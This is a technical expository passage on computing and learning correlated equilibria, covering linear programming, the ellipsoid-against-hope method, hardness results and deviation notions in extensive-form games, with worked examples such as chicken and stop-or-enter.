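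For low accuracy, the bound is tight up to the exponent of $\log m$. The proof uses only a polynomial number of deviations. For a set of that size, the reduction of Gordon and colleagues needs on the order of $\log m/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which is a power of $\log m$ at this accuracy. The argument needs some non-constant deviations, and it does not seem to extend to coarse correlated equilibrium.

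Outside matrix games, one hardness result applies to all algorithms but depends on a conjecture. Pollatos and Marchesi cite a 2026 proof for games whose strategy sets are polytopes. If the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture is true, it is PPAD-hard to find a sufficiently accurate correlated equilibrium of these games that mixes only polynomially many strategy combinations. Roughly, the conjecture is that approximate Nash equilibria of games with many players remain hard to find even if a small fraction of the players may act against their own interests.

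## Computing an equilibrium by linear programming

Someone who knows every player's payoffs can compute an equilibrium without simulating any learning. In a normal-form game the unknowns are the probabilities $\mu(a)$, one for each combination of actions, which must be non-negative and sum to one. For a CCE they must also satisfy

$$\sum_a \mu(a)\,\big[u_i(b, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big] \le 0$$

for every player $i$ and every action $b$. For a CE, every off-diagonal entry of the gain table, $g_i(a,b)$, must be at most zero. All these conditions are linear in $\mu$, so they form a linear program. If player $i$ has $m_i$ actions, its size is as follows:

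| Game | Variables | Inequalities for CCE | Inequalities for CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | $\prod_i m_i$ | $\sum_i m_i$ | $\sum_i m_i(m_i - 1)$ |
| 2 players, 100 actions each | 10,000 | 200 | 19,800 |
| 10 players, 10 actions each | $10^{10}$ | 100 | 900 |
| 100 players, 2 actions each | about $10^{30}$ | 200 | 200 |

The program can also maximise any linear function of $\mu$, such as the sum of the players' payoffs. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), this takes time polynomial in the number of combinations of actions. The computation is therefore fast for two players but impractical for a hundred.

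### The best equilibrium of chicken

In chicken there are four unknowns. Let $\mu_{SG}$ be the probability that driver 1 stops and driver 2 goes, and name the others in the same way. The CE inequalities are

$$\mu_{SS} \le 5\mu_{SG}, \qquad \mu_{SS} \le 5\mu_{GS}, \qquad 5\mu_{GG} \le \mu_{GS}, \qquad 5\mu_{GG} \le \mu_{SG} .$$

The first inequality, for example, ensures that driver 1 does not gain on average by going after hearing "stop", since going gains 1 if driver 2 also stops and loses 5 if driver 2 goes. The total payoff is $\mu_{SG} + \mu_{GS} - 10\mu_{GG}$. It is at most 1, and it equals 1 exactly when $\mu_{SG} + \mu_{GS} = 1$, meaning that one driver stops and the other goes. Every lottery over those two outcomes satisfies the inequalities, so all of them are optimal, including the unfair ones.

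We can single out the traffic light by maximising the smaller of the two payoffs instead. This is still a linear program, because we can add a variable $t$, require each driver's payoff to be at least $t$, and maximise $t$. Since the payoffs add up to at most 1, $t$ is at most 1/2, and only the traffic light achieves this value.

The inequalities matter more in the version of chicken used by Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*. There each driver gets 4 if both stop and 0 if both go, and otherwise the one who goes gets 5 and the other gets 1. Both stopping has the highest total, 8, but a driver who was sure that the other would stop would go. The CE inequalities for "stop" are now $\mu_{SS} \le \mu_{SG}$ and $\mu_{SS} \le \mu_{GS}$, so $\mu_{SS}$ is at most 1/3. The total payoff is

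$$8\mu_{SS} + 6\mu_{SG} + 6\mu_{GS} \le 6 + 2\mu_{SS} \le 6\tfrac{2}{3} .$$

A mediator reaches this maximum by giving probability 1/3 to each combination except the crash. The traffic light gives a total of 6, and the Nash equilibrium in which both drivers randomise gives 5.

For a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices must also be independent. That condition is not linear in $\mu$, which makes the problem much harder. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden note that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. Farina and Pipis (2024), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games*, note that with many players the problem remains PPAD-complete even if one accepts some constant error.

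### When there are too many combinations

With 100 players and two actions each, nobody could write down the $10^{30}$ variables, or even the payoffs. But most large games that people study have a compact description. For example, in a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game against every other player, uses the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. With 100 players there are 4,950 two-player games, each with eight payoffs, so 39,600 payoffs describe the whole game. An algorithm for this game should take time polynomial in the size of that description.

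If a linear program has a solution, it has one with no more positive variables than constraints, not counting the non-negativity conditions. Here, this means that some CE mixes at most 201 combinations. The difficulty is finding suitable ones among the $10^{30}$ possible combinations.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden solved this problem with a method they named "ellipsoid against hope". It turns a proof that correlated equilibria exist, which Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler published in 1989, into an algorithm. The proof considers what it would take for a game to have no CE. By linear programming duality, there would then be non-negative weights $y_i(a_i, b)$ on the internal deviations such that

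$$\sum_i \sum_{b \ne a_i} y_i(a_i, b)\,\big[u_i(b, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big] \ge 1 \quad \text{for every combination } a .$$

Under such weights, the weighted gains from the deviations would add up to a positive number whatever the mediator recommended, so every distribution would leave some player a profitable deviation. The search for these weights is called the dual program. It has one variable for each internal deviation, only 200 in the polymatrix example, but one constraint for each combination of actions.

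For any candidate weights, we can refute them by finding a distribution under which the weighted gains average zero. Treat $y_i(a,b)$ as the rate at which player $i$ switches from $a$ to $b$. After scaling, these rates define a Markov chain, and we let $x_i$ be its stationary distribution. If the players randomise independently according to these distributions, and $U_i(b)$ is the expected utility of action $b$ against the others, player $i$'s weighted gain is

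$$\sum_{a,b} x_i(a)\,y_i(a,b)\,\big[U_i(b) - U_i(a)\big] = \sum_b U_i(b)\Big[\sum_a x_i(a)\,y_i(a,b) - x_i(b)\sum_a y_i(b,a)\Big] = 0 .$$

The last bracket is the flow into action $b$ minus the flow out of it, which is zero in a stationary distribution. The weighted gain therefore averages zero, so it cannot be at least 1 for every combination, and the candidate fails. The stationary distribution used here as a counterexample is the same kind of fixed point that a learner plays in Blum and Mansour's algorithm.

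### Ellipsoid against hope in steps

The ellipsoid method looks for a point that satisfies a set of linear constraints. It keeps an ellipsoid that must contain the solutions it is looking for, tests the centre, and uses a violated constraint to cut part of the ellipsoid away. It then encloses what is left in a smaller ellipsoid and tests the new centre. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden run this method on the dual program, although they know that it has no solution:

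1. Take the centre of the current ellipsoid as the candidate weights $y$.
2. Compute the stationary distributions for $y$. Together they give a product distribution that refutes $y$, and hence a cut.
3. Store the product distribution, shrink the ellipsoid and repeat. After polynomially many steps the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution.
4. Solve a small linear program to mix the stored distributions so that no internal deviation has a positive gain.

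The mixture in the last step exists because the stored cuts rule out every candidate. If no mixture worked, then by duality some candidate weights would satisfy all the stored cuts. The small program has one variable for each stored distribution, so its size is polynomial. To use the result, a mediator draws one of the stored distributions according to the mixture, then draws each player's action independently from that distribution.

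Matching pennies is small enough to see the whole argument. Let $p$ and $q$ be the weights on player 1's switches from heads to tails and from tails to heads, and let $r$ and $s$ be the corresponding weights for player 2. In each combination the loser would gain 1 by switching and the winner would lose 1:

| Player 1, player 2 | Weighted gain | With $p=2$, $q=0$, $r=3$, $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | $r - p$ | 1 |
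| Heads, tails | $p - s$ | 1 |
| Tails, tails | $s - q$ | 1 |
| Tails, heads | $q - r$ | −3 |

The candidate in the last column satisfies three of the four constraints. Under its stationary distributions, player 1 always shows tails and player 2 shows heads with probability 1/4. The average weighted gain is $\tfrac{1}{4}(-3) + \tfrac{3}{4}(1) = 0$, which rules out the candidate. Every other candidate fails too, because the four weighted gains always add up to zero. This sum weights each combination equally, and the mixture with equal weights is the game's correlated equilibrium.

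### Which games the method covers

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden require that the numbers of players and of actions per player be polynomial in the size of the game's description, and that a player's expected utility when everyone randomises independently be computable in polynomial time. Without the second condition, even writing down the small linear program would require summing exponentially many terms.

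In a polymatrix game, we can compute a player's expected utility in each two-player game separately and add the results. In a graphical game, a player's payoff depends only on their neighbours in a network, so we can ignore everyone else. In a congestion game, players choose sets of resources, such as roads, and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it. We find the probability of each number of users by adding the players one at a time, then use these probabilities to compute the expected delay. The same paper covers scheduling, facility location, network design and symmetric games, among others.

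The original algorithm had a precision problem. Each cut is an average of many constraints and can need more digits than any of them, so the stored cuts might not rule out every candidate. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, describe a symmetric three-player game, found by Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, on which the algorithm can fail to return an exact CE. The algorithm uses only mixtures of symmetric product distributions, and the game's only CE of that form has irrational probabilities.

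Jiang and Leyton-Brown avoid the problem by refuting each candidate with a single combination of actions. They start from the product distribution and fix one player's action at a time, each time choosing one that keeps the average weighted gain at or below zero. In the matching-pennies example, player 1 already shows tails for certain. The weighted gain is −3 if player 2 shows heads and 1 if player 2 shows tails, so the method chooses heads. The the combination (tails, heads) gives the one constraint that the candidate violates. Because every cut is now an original constraint, the number of digits doesn't grow. The algorithm returns an exact CE with rational probabilities that mixes at most $1 + \sum_i m_i(m_i-1)$ combinations.

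### Other deviation sets

Farina and Pipis extend the method to other choices of Φ and to games in which a strategy is a point in a polytope. They describe it as a zero-sum game between a mediator, who chooses a distribution, and an opponent, who chooses a deviation for each player. The method works under three conditions:

- Each player's utility is linear in their own strategy, and there is a fast way to compute its expected gradient when the others randomise independently. The gradient plays the part of the utility vector in learning.
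- Φ consists of linear maps from the strategy set to itself.
- Φ is a polytope for which we can quickly test whether a given matrix belongs to it and, if not, find an inequality that the matrix violates.

For any choice of deviations, the mediator picks one fixed point per player, so that the deviations gain nothing. To get a single combination of pure strategies, Farina and Pipis write each fixed point as a mixture of at most $d+1$ corners of the player's strategy polytope, which is possible for any point in a $d$-dimensional polytope. They need to try only these corners for each player, even if the polytope has exponentially many. This removes the requirement that each player have few pure strategies, as long as $d$ stays small. The equilibrium mixes at most $\sum_i d_i^2$ combinations, where $d_i$ is the dimension of player $i$'s strategy set.

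The method therefore covers many of the deviation sets for which the reduction of Gordon and colleagues gives efficient learning, including the set of all linear deviations in a game tree. It does not cover full correlated equilibrium in a game tree, because some of the deviations are not linear. In *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) handle certain nonlinear deviations by running a second ellipsoid computation inside each step of the first.

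The mediator's answers only have to make the total gain zero or less. Farina and Pipis prove that finding the best answer, the distribution under which the chosen deviations lose the most, is NP-hard. Their proof uses constant deviations in game trees, so the problem is hard even without a rich Φ.

### Finding a good equilibrium

The ellipsoid method returns some equilibrium, but we can't choose which one. Suppose we want the CE with the highest total payoff. A candidate solution to the dual program then includes, along with the weights, a number $z$ proposed as an upper bound on the total payoff of every CE. To refute the candidate, we need a combination whose total payoff, minus the weighted gains from deviating, exceeds $z$. A product distribution with zero average gain is no longer enough. If all the weights are zero, we have to decide whether any combination has a total payoff above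 $z$, which is already NP-hard in many compact games.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden prove that finding an optimal CE is NP-hard in most of the classes for which they can find some CE, including polymatrix, congestion and scheduling games. Their proof for graphical games starts from a logical formula whose clauses have three variables each. Each variable has a player who chooses "true" or "false" and always earns 0. Each clause has a player who picks a variable in the clause and earns 1 if that variable's value makes the clause true. It is easy to find an equilibrium by giving the variables any values and letting each clause player pick a variable that makes the clause true, if there is one. But all the clause players can earn 1 at once only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard.

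An optimal CE can still be computed in polynomial time in anonymous games, where a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action and not on who they are, and in graphical games whose network is close enough to a tree. *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (2011) shows more generally that it is enough to be able to find, in polynomial time, the combination of actions with the highest total payoff after adjusting for the weighted gains from deviating.

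Computing even a decent equilibrium is hard in general. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) shows that in compact games it is NP-hard to decide whether any CCE has a higher total payoff than the worst one.

Their construction takes a game in which it is hard to decide whether the total payoff can reach some target, and gives every player an extra action, opting out. With ten players and a target of 8, the new payoffs could be:

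| Who opts out | Each player who opts out gets | Everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | A tenth of the original total |
| One player | 0.8 | 0 |
| Two or more players | 0.1 | 0 |

If everyone opts out, the total is 1 and nobody gains by changing. No CCE has a lower total, because a player who commits to opting out always gets at least 0.1. If the original total can reach 8, the combination with the highest total is an equilibrium, since each player gets at least 0.8 and would get only 0.8 by opting out.

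Now suppose that the original total can never reach 8. Combinations in which somebody opts out have a total of at most 1, so a CCE with a higher total must sometimes recommend that nobody opt out. In those cases every player gets less than 0.8 and would do better by opting out. In all other cases, opting out does not lower a player's payoff. Always opting out is therefore a profitable constant deviation, so the distribution cannot be a CCE. Hence every CCE has a total of exactly 1. A method for deciding whether there is a CCE with a total above 1 would therefore also solve the original problem, which becomes intractable as the number of players grows.

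The same construction works for CE and for maximising the smallest payoff. Accepting approximate equilibria doesn't help much. With $n$ players, learning finds some $1/(2n^3)$-CCE in polynomial time, but Barman and Ligett prove that finding one whose total payoff is at least $1 + 1/n$ times that of the worst CCE is NP-hard under randomised reductions.

These results concern the hardest games in a class. Barman and Ligett also give an efficient algorithm for approximate CE with nearly optimal total payoff in aggregative games, where a player's payoff depends on their own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as the total output in a market. For other games, Jiang and Leyton-Brown suggest the heuristic of using a combination with a high total payoff when several would refute a candidate. This makes good outcomes available to the final mixture but doesn't guarantee that the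 mixture has a high total payoff.

### Learning or the ellipsoid method?

If the list of all combinations fits in a computer's memory, the explicit linear program is usually the best choice, because it is exact and can optimise over equilibria. With many players, the choice between learning and the ellipsoid-against-hope algorithm depends mainly on the required accuracy ε.

The tutorial chapter *Ellipsoid Against Hope* compares the running times of no-regret learning and the ellipsoid method. Learning with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to reach an ε-approximate equilibrium, while the ellipsoid method takes time polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Tightening ε from 0.01 to $10^{-6}$ multiplies the number of learning rounds by 100 million but only triples $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

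However, the polynomial for the ellipsoid method is large. Jiang and Leyton-Brown bound the number of steps by about $35N^6 \ln u$, where $N = \sum_i m_i^2$ and $u$ is the largest payoff when payoffs are integers. For 100 players with two actions each and payoffs up to 100, this is about $7 \times 10^{17}$ steps. With payoffs rescaled to $[0, 1]$, the bound for Blum and Mansour's algorithm guarantees a swap gap of 0.01 after about 55,000 rounds. On these bounds, learning needs fewer iterations unless the target swap gap ε is below about $3 \times 10^{-9}$. Jiang and Leyton-Brown say their estimate can be improved, so the true crossover may be at a much larger ε.

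For a game with many players, learning is the sensible default when an error of about a percent is acceptable, and it is the only one of the two methods that works when the players keep their payoffs private. The ellipsoid method suits someone who knows the whole game and needs an exact equilibrium, or an ε so small that running $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds is impractical. A mediator who makes some recommendations very rarely may need such a small ε to ensure that a player who receives one of them also gains little by deviating.

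## Deviation sets for games played in stages

In poker or a negotiation, players move several times and learn things along the way. An extensive-form game represents such a situation as a tree. At each node, either a player chooses a branch or the branch is random with known probabilities, and each leaf gives the players' payoffs.

Players may not know where in the tree they are. In poker, nodes that differ only in the opponent's cards look the same. A group of nodes that a player cannot tell apart is an information set, and the player must act the same way at all of them. The usual assumption is perfect recall, which means players never forget what they have seen or done.

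### Plans and sequences

A pure strategy in a game tree is a plan that specifies an action at every information set the player might reach. A player who receives one of 52 cards and then either bets or checks has 52 information sets and therefore $2^{52}$ plans, about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$.

We could treat each plan as an action in a matrix game. The CCE of that game is the normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE) of the tree, and its CE is the normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE). But the card player's gain table would have about $2 \times 10^{31}$ entries. Restricting Φ to internal deviations doesn't help, because a small internal gap means little with so many plans.

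The sequence form is a much shorter description. A sequence is the list of a player's own actions up to and including a particular one. A strategy $x$ assigns to each sequence $\sigma$ the product of the probabilities with which the player takes the actions in it. The empty sequence has $x[\varnothing] = 1$. If $p_j$ is the sequence that leads to information set $j$, and $ja$ is the same sequence followed by action $a$, then

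$$x[p_j] = \sum_a x[ja] .$$

The card player has only 105 sequences, two for each card plus the empty sequence. Plans are the strategies whose entries are all 0 or 1. A player's expected payoff is linear in $x$ because the probability of reaching a leaf equals the entry of $x$ for the player's last sequence times factors that depend only on chance and the other players.

In a matrix game, allowing all linear maps gives the same equilibria as allowing all maps, but in many game trees it does not. The card player's strategies form a 52-dimensional set, so a linear map's values at 53 suitable plans determine its values at all the others. Most maps from plans to plans are therefore not linear, which allows for several notions between NFCCE and NFCE. These notions differ in what a player can learn from the mediator before deciding whether to obey.

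### Stop or enter

Anagnostides and colleagues give an example where the timing of the recommendations is decisive. Player 1 can stop and earn 5/4, or enter a second stage. There, both players simultaneously choose Bach or Stravinsky, with these payoffs:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The mediator recommends that player 1 enter. A fair coin determines whether both players should then choose Bach or both should choose Stravinsky. If both obey, player 1 earns 3/2 on average.

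Suppose player 1 learns the result of the coin toss only after entering. Entering is then worth 3/2, which is more than the 5/4 from stopping, and after entering player 1 does best by choosing the same composer as player 2. But if player 1 sees the whole plan in advance, stopping whenever the planned composer is Stravinsky earns 5/4 instead of 1. The planned composer is Stravinsky half the time, so this deviation gains 1/8 on average, and the plan is not an NFCE.

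Backward induction misses this deviation because it solves the second stage first and replaces it with its average value of 3/2. The mediator could remove the problem by recommending that player 1 stop whenever the coin selects Stravinsky. Player 1 would then earn 13/8 on average and could not gain from knowing the plan, since entering when player 2 chooses Stravinsky yields at most 1.

### From seeing nothing to seeing the whole plan

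The main notions are, from the weakest to the strictest:

| Notion | What a deviating player can learn |
|---|---|
| NFCCE | Nothing |
| Extensive-form CCE (EFCCE) | Each recommendation on the way, but only after committing to obey it |
| Extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) | Each recommendation on reaching its information set, up to the first disobedience |
| Private communication equilibrium | One recommendation per information set reached, possibly for a different information set |
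| Linear correlated equilibrium (LCE) | Any number of recommendations at any time, along one path through the player's decisions |
| NFCE | The whole plan before play |

For NFCCE, Φ contains the constant maps, and for NFCE it contains all maps from plans to plans. EFCE uses trigger deviations. A trigger deviation consists of an information set $j$, an action $a$ at $j$, and a continuation strategy $\hat\pi$ for $j$ and everything after it. The player obeys unless the mediator recommends $a$ at $j$. In that case the player ignores this recommendation and all later ones, and follows $\hat\pi$. *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, by Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021), writes this as a linear map. Sequences that do not pass through $j$ keep their values. For a sequence $\sigma$ that ends at $j$ or later,

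$$\phi(x)[\sigma] = \hat\pi[\sigma]\,x[ja] + \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \sigma \text{ begins with } ja,\\ x[\sigma] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the plan $x$ prescribes $ja$, then $x[ja] = 1$ and $\hat\pi$ replaces the plan's actions from $j$ on. Otherwise, $x[ja] = 0$ and the plan is unchanged.

EFCCE uses coarse trigger deviations, which specify only $j$ and $\hat\pi$. The player obeys until reaching $j$, then follows $\hat\pi$ without looking at the recommendation. *Efficient Decentralized Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Coarse Correlated Equilibrium* (Farina, Celli and Sandholm, 2021) places this notion between the other two, since every EFCE is an EFCCE and every EFCCE is an NFCCE. As in matrix games, these inclusions hold because gains add up. The gain from a coarse trigger deviation is the sum of the gains from the trigger deviations for the different actions at $j$.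 The gain from a constant deviation is the sum of the gains from coarse trigger deviations at the information sets where the player might move first.

To test a distribution for EFCE, we go through the possible triggers one at a time. Given that the mediator has recommended $a$ at $j$, the best continuation can be found by working backwards from the leaves. In the stop-or-enter game, player 1 has three triggers that can occur:

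| Player 1 hears | Best alternative | It earns | Obeying earns | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | Stop | 5/4 | 3/2 | −1/4 |
| Bach | Stravinsky | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Stravinsky | Bach | 0 | 1 | −1/2 |

The last two gains are averages over all rounds, and each of these recommendations occurs in half of them. Player 2 would also lose by choosing the other composer, so the mediator's plan is an EFCE.

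The weaker notions are distinct. If every player has only one information set, EFCCE is the same as CCE and EFCE is the same as CE. Moulin and Vial's three-cell lottery is therefore an EFCCE but not an EFCE.

The following game has an NFCCE that is not an EFCCE. A fair coin sends player 1 to one of two rooms, where player 1 picks 0 or 1. In room 1, player 1 gets a payoff of 1 for picking the same bit as player 2 and 0 otherwise, and the mediator recommends the same random bit to both. In room 2, picking 0 gives player 1 a payoff of 0 and picking 1 gives 0.4, and the mediator recommends 0. Player 2's payoff is always 0. Player 1 gets 0.5 on average by obeying, and the best fixed plan gives only $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.4 = 0.45$, so this is an NFCCE. It is not an EFCCE, because player 1 would gain 0.2 by obeying in room 1 and committing to 1 in room 2.

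### What linear deviations mean

The linear correlated equilibrium (LCE) is the Φ-equilibrium in which Φ contains all linear maps from a player's set of sequence-form strategies to itself. This algebraic definition doesn't make it obvious what a player who uses such a deviation is doing. *Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms for Linear Correlated Equilibria* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2023) describes the deviation as a conversation with the mediator.

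The mediator holds a plan $x$. While playing the real game, the player also plays an imaginary one with the mediator. At any time, the player can name an information set that could come next in the imaginary game, and the mediator replies with the action that $x$ prescribes there. The player can ask several questions before making a real move, or none. Each question moves the imaginary game further down the tree, and the player cannot go back to another branch. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting maps untimed communication deviations and prove that they are exactly the linear deviations.

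One half of the proof is short. Let $A(\sigma, \tau)$ be the probability that the player completes the real sequence $\sigma$ with the imaginary game at $\tau$, provided that the mediator's answers lead to $\tau$. A plan $x$ gives those answers exactly when $x[\tau] = 1$. The probability that the player completes $\sigma$ is therefore

$$\phi(x)[\sigma] = \sum_\tau A(\sigma, \tau)\,x[\tau] ,$$

which is linear in $x$.

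For the converse, we have to turn an arbitrary linear map into a conversation. The map's coefficients may be negative, even though the probabilities it produces are not. Working backward from the last information sets, we can subtract the smallest action coefficient at each set from all the action coefficients there, and add it to the coefficient of the sequence leading to that set. This doesn't change the map's output on actual strategies, because $x[p_j] = \sum_a x[ja]$. At the end, no coefficient is negative. Zhang and colleagues then show that the new coefficients describe a consistent way of asking questions and acting on the replies.

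In the stop-or-enter game, the profitable deviation is to ask two questions before the first move. The mediator answers "enter" to the first question, and the player then asks about the second stage. On hearing "Stravinsky", the player stops. Let $E$ stand for entering, $EB$ for entering and choosing Bach, and $ES$ for entering and choosing Stravinsky. The deviation is

$$\phi(x)[\text{Stop}] = x[\text{Stop}] + x[ES], \qquad \phi(x)[E] = \phi(x)[EB] = x[EB], \qquad \phi(x)[ES] = 0 .$$

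Each entry is linear in $x$, and the new strategy is valid because $x[\text{Stop}] + x[ES] + x[EB] = 1$. LCE therefore already excludes the mediator's plan. LCE and NFCE coincide in this game because every map from plans to plans is linear for both players. Player 1 has only three plans in sequence form, which are the corners of a triangle, and player 2 has only two plans.

A private communication equilibrium allows fewer conversations, because the player must ask exactly one question at each information set reached, before acting there. The stop-or-enter plan is a private communication equilibrium because the one question player 1 can ask before the first move reveals only the recommendation to enter.

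Being able to delay a question can also help. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, chance takes player 1 to one of three information sets, $A$, $B$ or $C$. At $C$, player 1 can choose a safe action or a risky one, which leads to one of two guessing games selected by chance. The recommendation at $A$ reveals the right guess in the first game, and the recommendation at $B$ reveals it in the second. If player 1 must ask exactly one question at $C$, they have to choose between asking about $A$ and $B$ before knowing which game will come up. An untimed deviation can take the risky action first, then ask about $A$ or $B$ once the game is known.

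Zhang and colleagues prove that timed and untimed deviations coincide exactly when no path through the game gives the player more than one decision, provided that every decision offers a real choice. They also show that any outcome that is stable against untimed conversations with a mediator that sends more elaborate messages can also arise when the mediator only recommends actions.

### Several mediators

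A single conversation is not enough to exploit every plan. Take the two rooms again, but now with nothing at stake in room 2. The mediator draws two independent random bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, as player 1's recommendations for rooms 1 and 2. By obeying, player 1 matches player 2 half the time in room 1. What player 1 can gain depends on what the mediator recommends to player 2:

| Player 2's bit | Player 1's best deviation in room 1 | Gain | The distribution is |
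|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | Ask about room 2 and copy the answer | 1/4 | An EFCE but not an LCE |
| 0 if $x_1 = x_2$, otherwise 1 | Ask about both rooms and combine the answers | 1/4 | An LCE but not an NFCE |

In the second case, neither bit alone gives any information about player 2's bit. Asking about one room takes the imaginary game into that room, so a player with only one mediator cannot ask about the other room. A player who sees the whole plan knows both bits and can compute the winning bit, $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, which is a polynomial of degree two.

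*Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* therefore gives the player $k$ mediators with the same plan, and the player can lead them down different paths. Zero mediators give the constant deviations and one gives the linear deviations. If the player's decision tree has $N$ leaves, $N$ mediators are enough for all deviations. The two-room example generalises to $k+1$ rooms, where player 2's bit shows whether player 1's recommendations contain an odd number of ones. Player 1 can work out this bit from all $k+1$ answers but learns nothing about it from any $k$ of them. Each additional mediator can therefore make the equilibrium notion stricter.

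Each additional mediator also makes the player's problem about $N$ times as large, because the player must track one more imaginary game. With $N = 100$, the number of combined end states is 10,000 for one mediator, a million for two and a trillion for five. The paper's algorithm reaches a regret per round of ε after $N^{O(k)}/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, each taking time $N^{O(k)}/\varepsilon$, which is polynomial for any fixed $k$. Since the deviations are no longer linear, the learner plays expected fixed points.

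One can also define the intermediate notions by polynomial degree. A deviation with $k$ mediators is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in $x$, because the probability that $k$ conversations all reach given points is a product of $k$ entries of $x$. Conversely, if every decision has two options and the tree has depth $d$, the paper shows that $O((kd)^3)$ mediators are enough for all polynomials of degree $k$ that map plans to plans. The number of rounds then rises to $N^{O((kd)^3)}/\varepsilon^2$, so the polynomial notion is practical only for low degrees and shallow trees.

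### Deviations that return to obedience

In a trigger deviation, the player never obeys again after the first disobedience. *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (2020) belongs to a line of work by Dustin Morrill and co-authors that also considers players who resume obeying. Its taxonomy includes the following types, each built around an information set $j$:

| Deviation | Before $j$ | At $j$ | After $j$ |
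|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Obey | Replace one recommended action | Obey |
| Causal | Obey | Replace one recommended action | Follow a fixed plan |
| Counterfactual | Steer towards $j$, whatever the recommendations | Replace one recommended action | Obey |

Causal deviations are the trigger deviations. The "blind" version of each type chooses the action at $j$ without looking at the recommendation, so the blind causal deviations are the coarse trigger deviations of EFCCE. Players can resume obeying after deviating only if the mediator makes recommendations even at information sets that its plan rules out. For example, it must recommend what to do after entering even when the plan was to stop.

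Two more plans for the stop-or-enter game show that action and causal deviations are incomparable. In the first, the mediator recommends "stop" to player 1 and Bach to player 2. If player 1 enters anyway, the mediator recommends Stravinsky to player 1. No action deviation helps player 1, because entering and then obeying earns 0, and disobeying only the second recommendation has no effect if player 1 stops. A causal deviation can disobey both recommendations, which earns 2 instead of 5/4.

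In the second plan, the mediator again recommends "stop", but if player 1 enters, a fair coin selects the same composer for both players. Player 1 can now earn 3/2 with an action deviation, by entering and then obeying. Under a causal deviation, player 1 has to choose a composer in advance, and so earns at most 1 after entering.

Counterfactual deviations are profitable against both plans, but they don't include every useful causal deviation. Suppose player 1 can first earn 2 by picking the same side of a coin as player 2, and the mediator recommends the same random side to both. The first of the two plans then follows. Player 1 doesn't learn the result of the coin game until the end. Obeying earns $2 + \tfrac54 = 3.25$. A causal deviation can obey in the coin game and, after a recommendation of heads, enter and choose Bach, which gains 3/8 on average. A counterfactual deviation that ends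 with choosing Bach has to play towards that choice from the start, so it picks the same side of the coin whatever the recommendation, wins the coin game only half the time, and earns $1 + 2 = 3$.

Behavioural deviations are a more general class. The player works down the tree and decides at each information set what to do with the recommendation there, using only recommendations already seen. No behavioural deviation is profitable against the original stop-or-enter plan, because the player cannot use the second-stage recommendation when choosing whether to enter, but a linear deviation is profitable. An action deviation, which is behavioural, is profitable against the plan that recommends "stop" with a coin toss in reserve. That plan is nevertheless an LCE and an NFCE in sequence form, which records only that player 1 stops. If the mediator also showed player 1 the unused recommendation,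 player 1 would enter on seeing "Bach". Anyone who uses these notions therefore has to specify whether a plan includes recommendations at information sets that the plan itself makes unreachable.

*Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm, extensive-form regret minimization, that works for any chosen set of behavioural deviations. A 2021 version of the paper notes that using all of them is generally intractable. It identifies four smaller sets, the partial sequence deviations, that are efficient to use and together cover the external, causal, action and counterfactual types. A player who uses a partial sequence deviation can disobey recommendations along one stretch of the game tree and then obey them again. The corrected version claims efficiency only for games of moderate length.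 In experiments on benchmark games, stronger deviation types typically performed better, and the strongest partial sequence type often did nearly as well as the full behavioural set.

### Learning an EFCE

A variant of the ellipsoid-against-hope method finds exact EFCEs in polynomial time, but in practice it did not scale beyond toy problems. Farina, Celli and colleagues call it a long-standing open question whether players could learn an EFCE without knowing each other's payoffs. Andrea Celli and co-authors gave the first procedure for doing so in 2020, which converges in the limit. The 2021 paper by Farina, Celli and colleagues adds guarantees that hold after a finite number of rounds, by applying the reduction of Gordon and colleagues to trigger deviations.

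The reduction needs an algorithm that minimises external regret over the trigger deviations. There are too many to list, because each trigger has exponentially many continuation plans. But the choice splits into two parts:

1. For each trigger, one learner chooses a continuation strategy. It can use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard algorithm for game trees that runs a small learner at each information set.
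2. Another learner chooses how much weight to give each trigger.

The total regret is at most the regret of the second learner plus the largest regret of any learner for a single trigger. If the player has $M$ sequences and payoffs vary by at most $D$, this gives a bound of $2DM\sqrt{T}$.

The player then needs a fixed point of the weighted mixture of trigger deviations. Farina, Celli and colleagues compute it from the top of the tree downwards, one information set at a time. Suppose the mixture in the stop-or-enter game is

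| Trigger | Continuation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Enter, then choose each composer with probability 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Enter | Stop | 1/2 |
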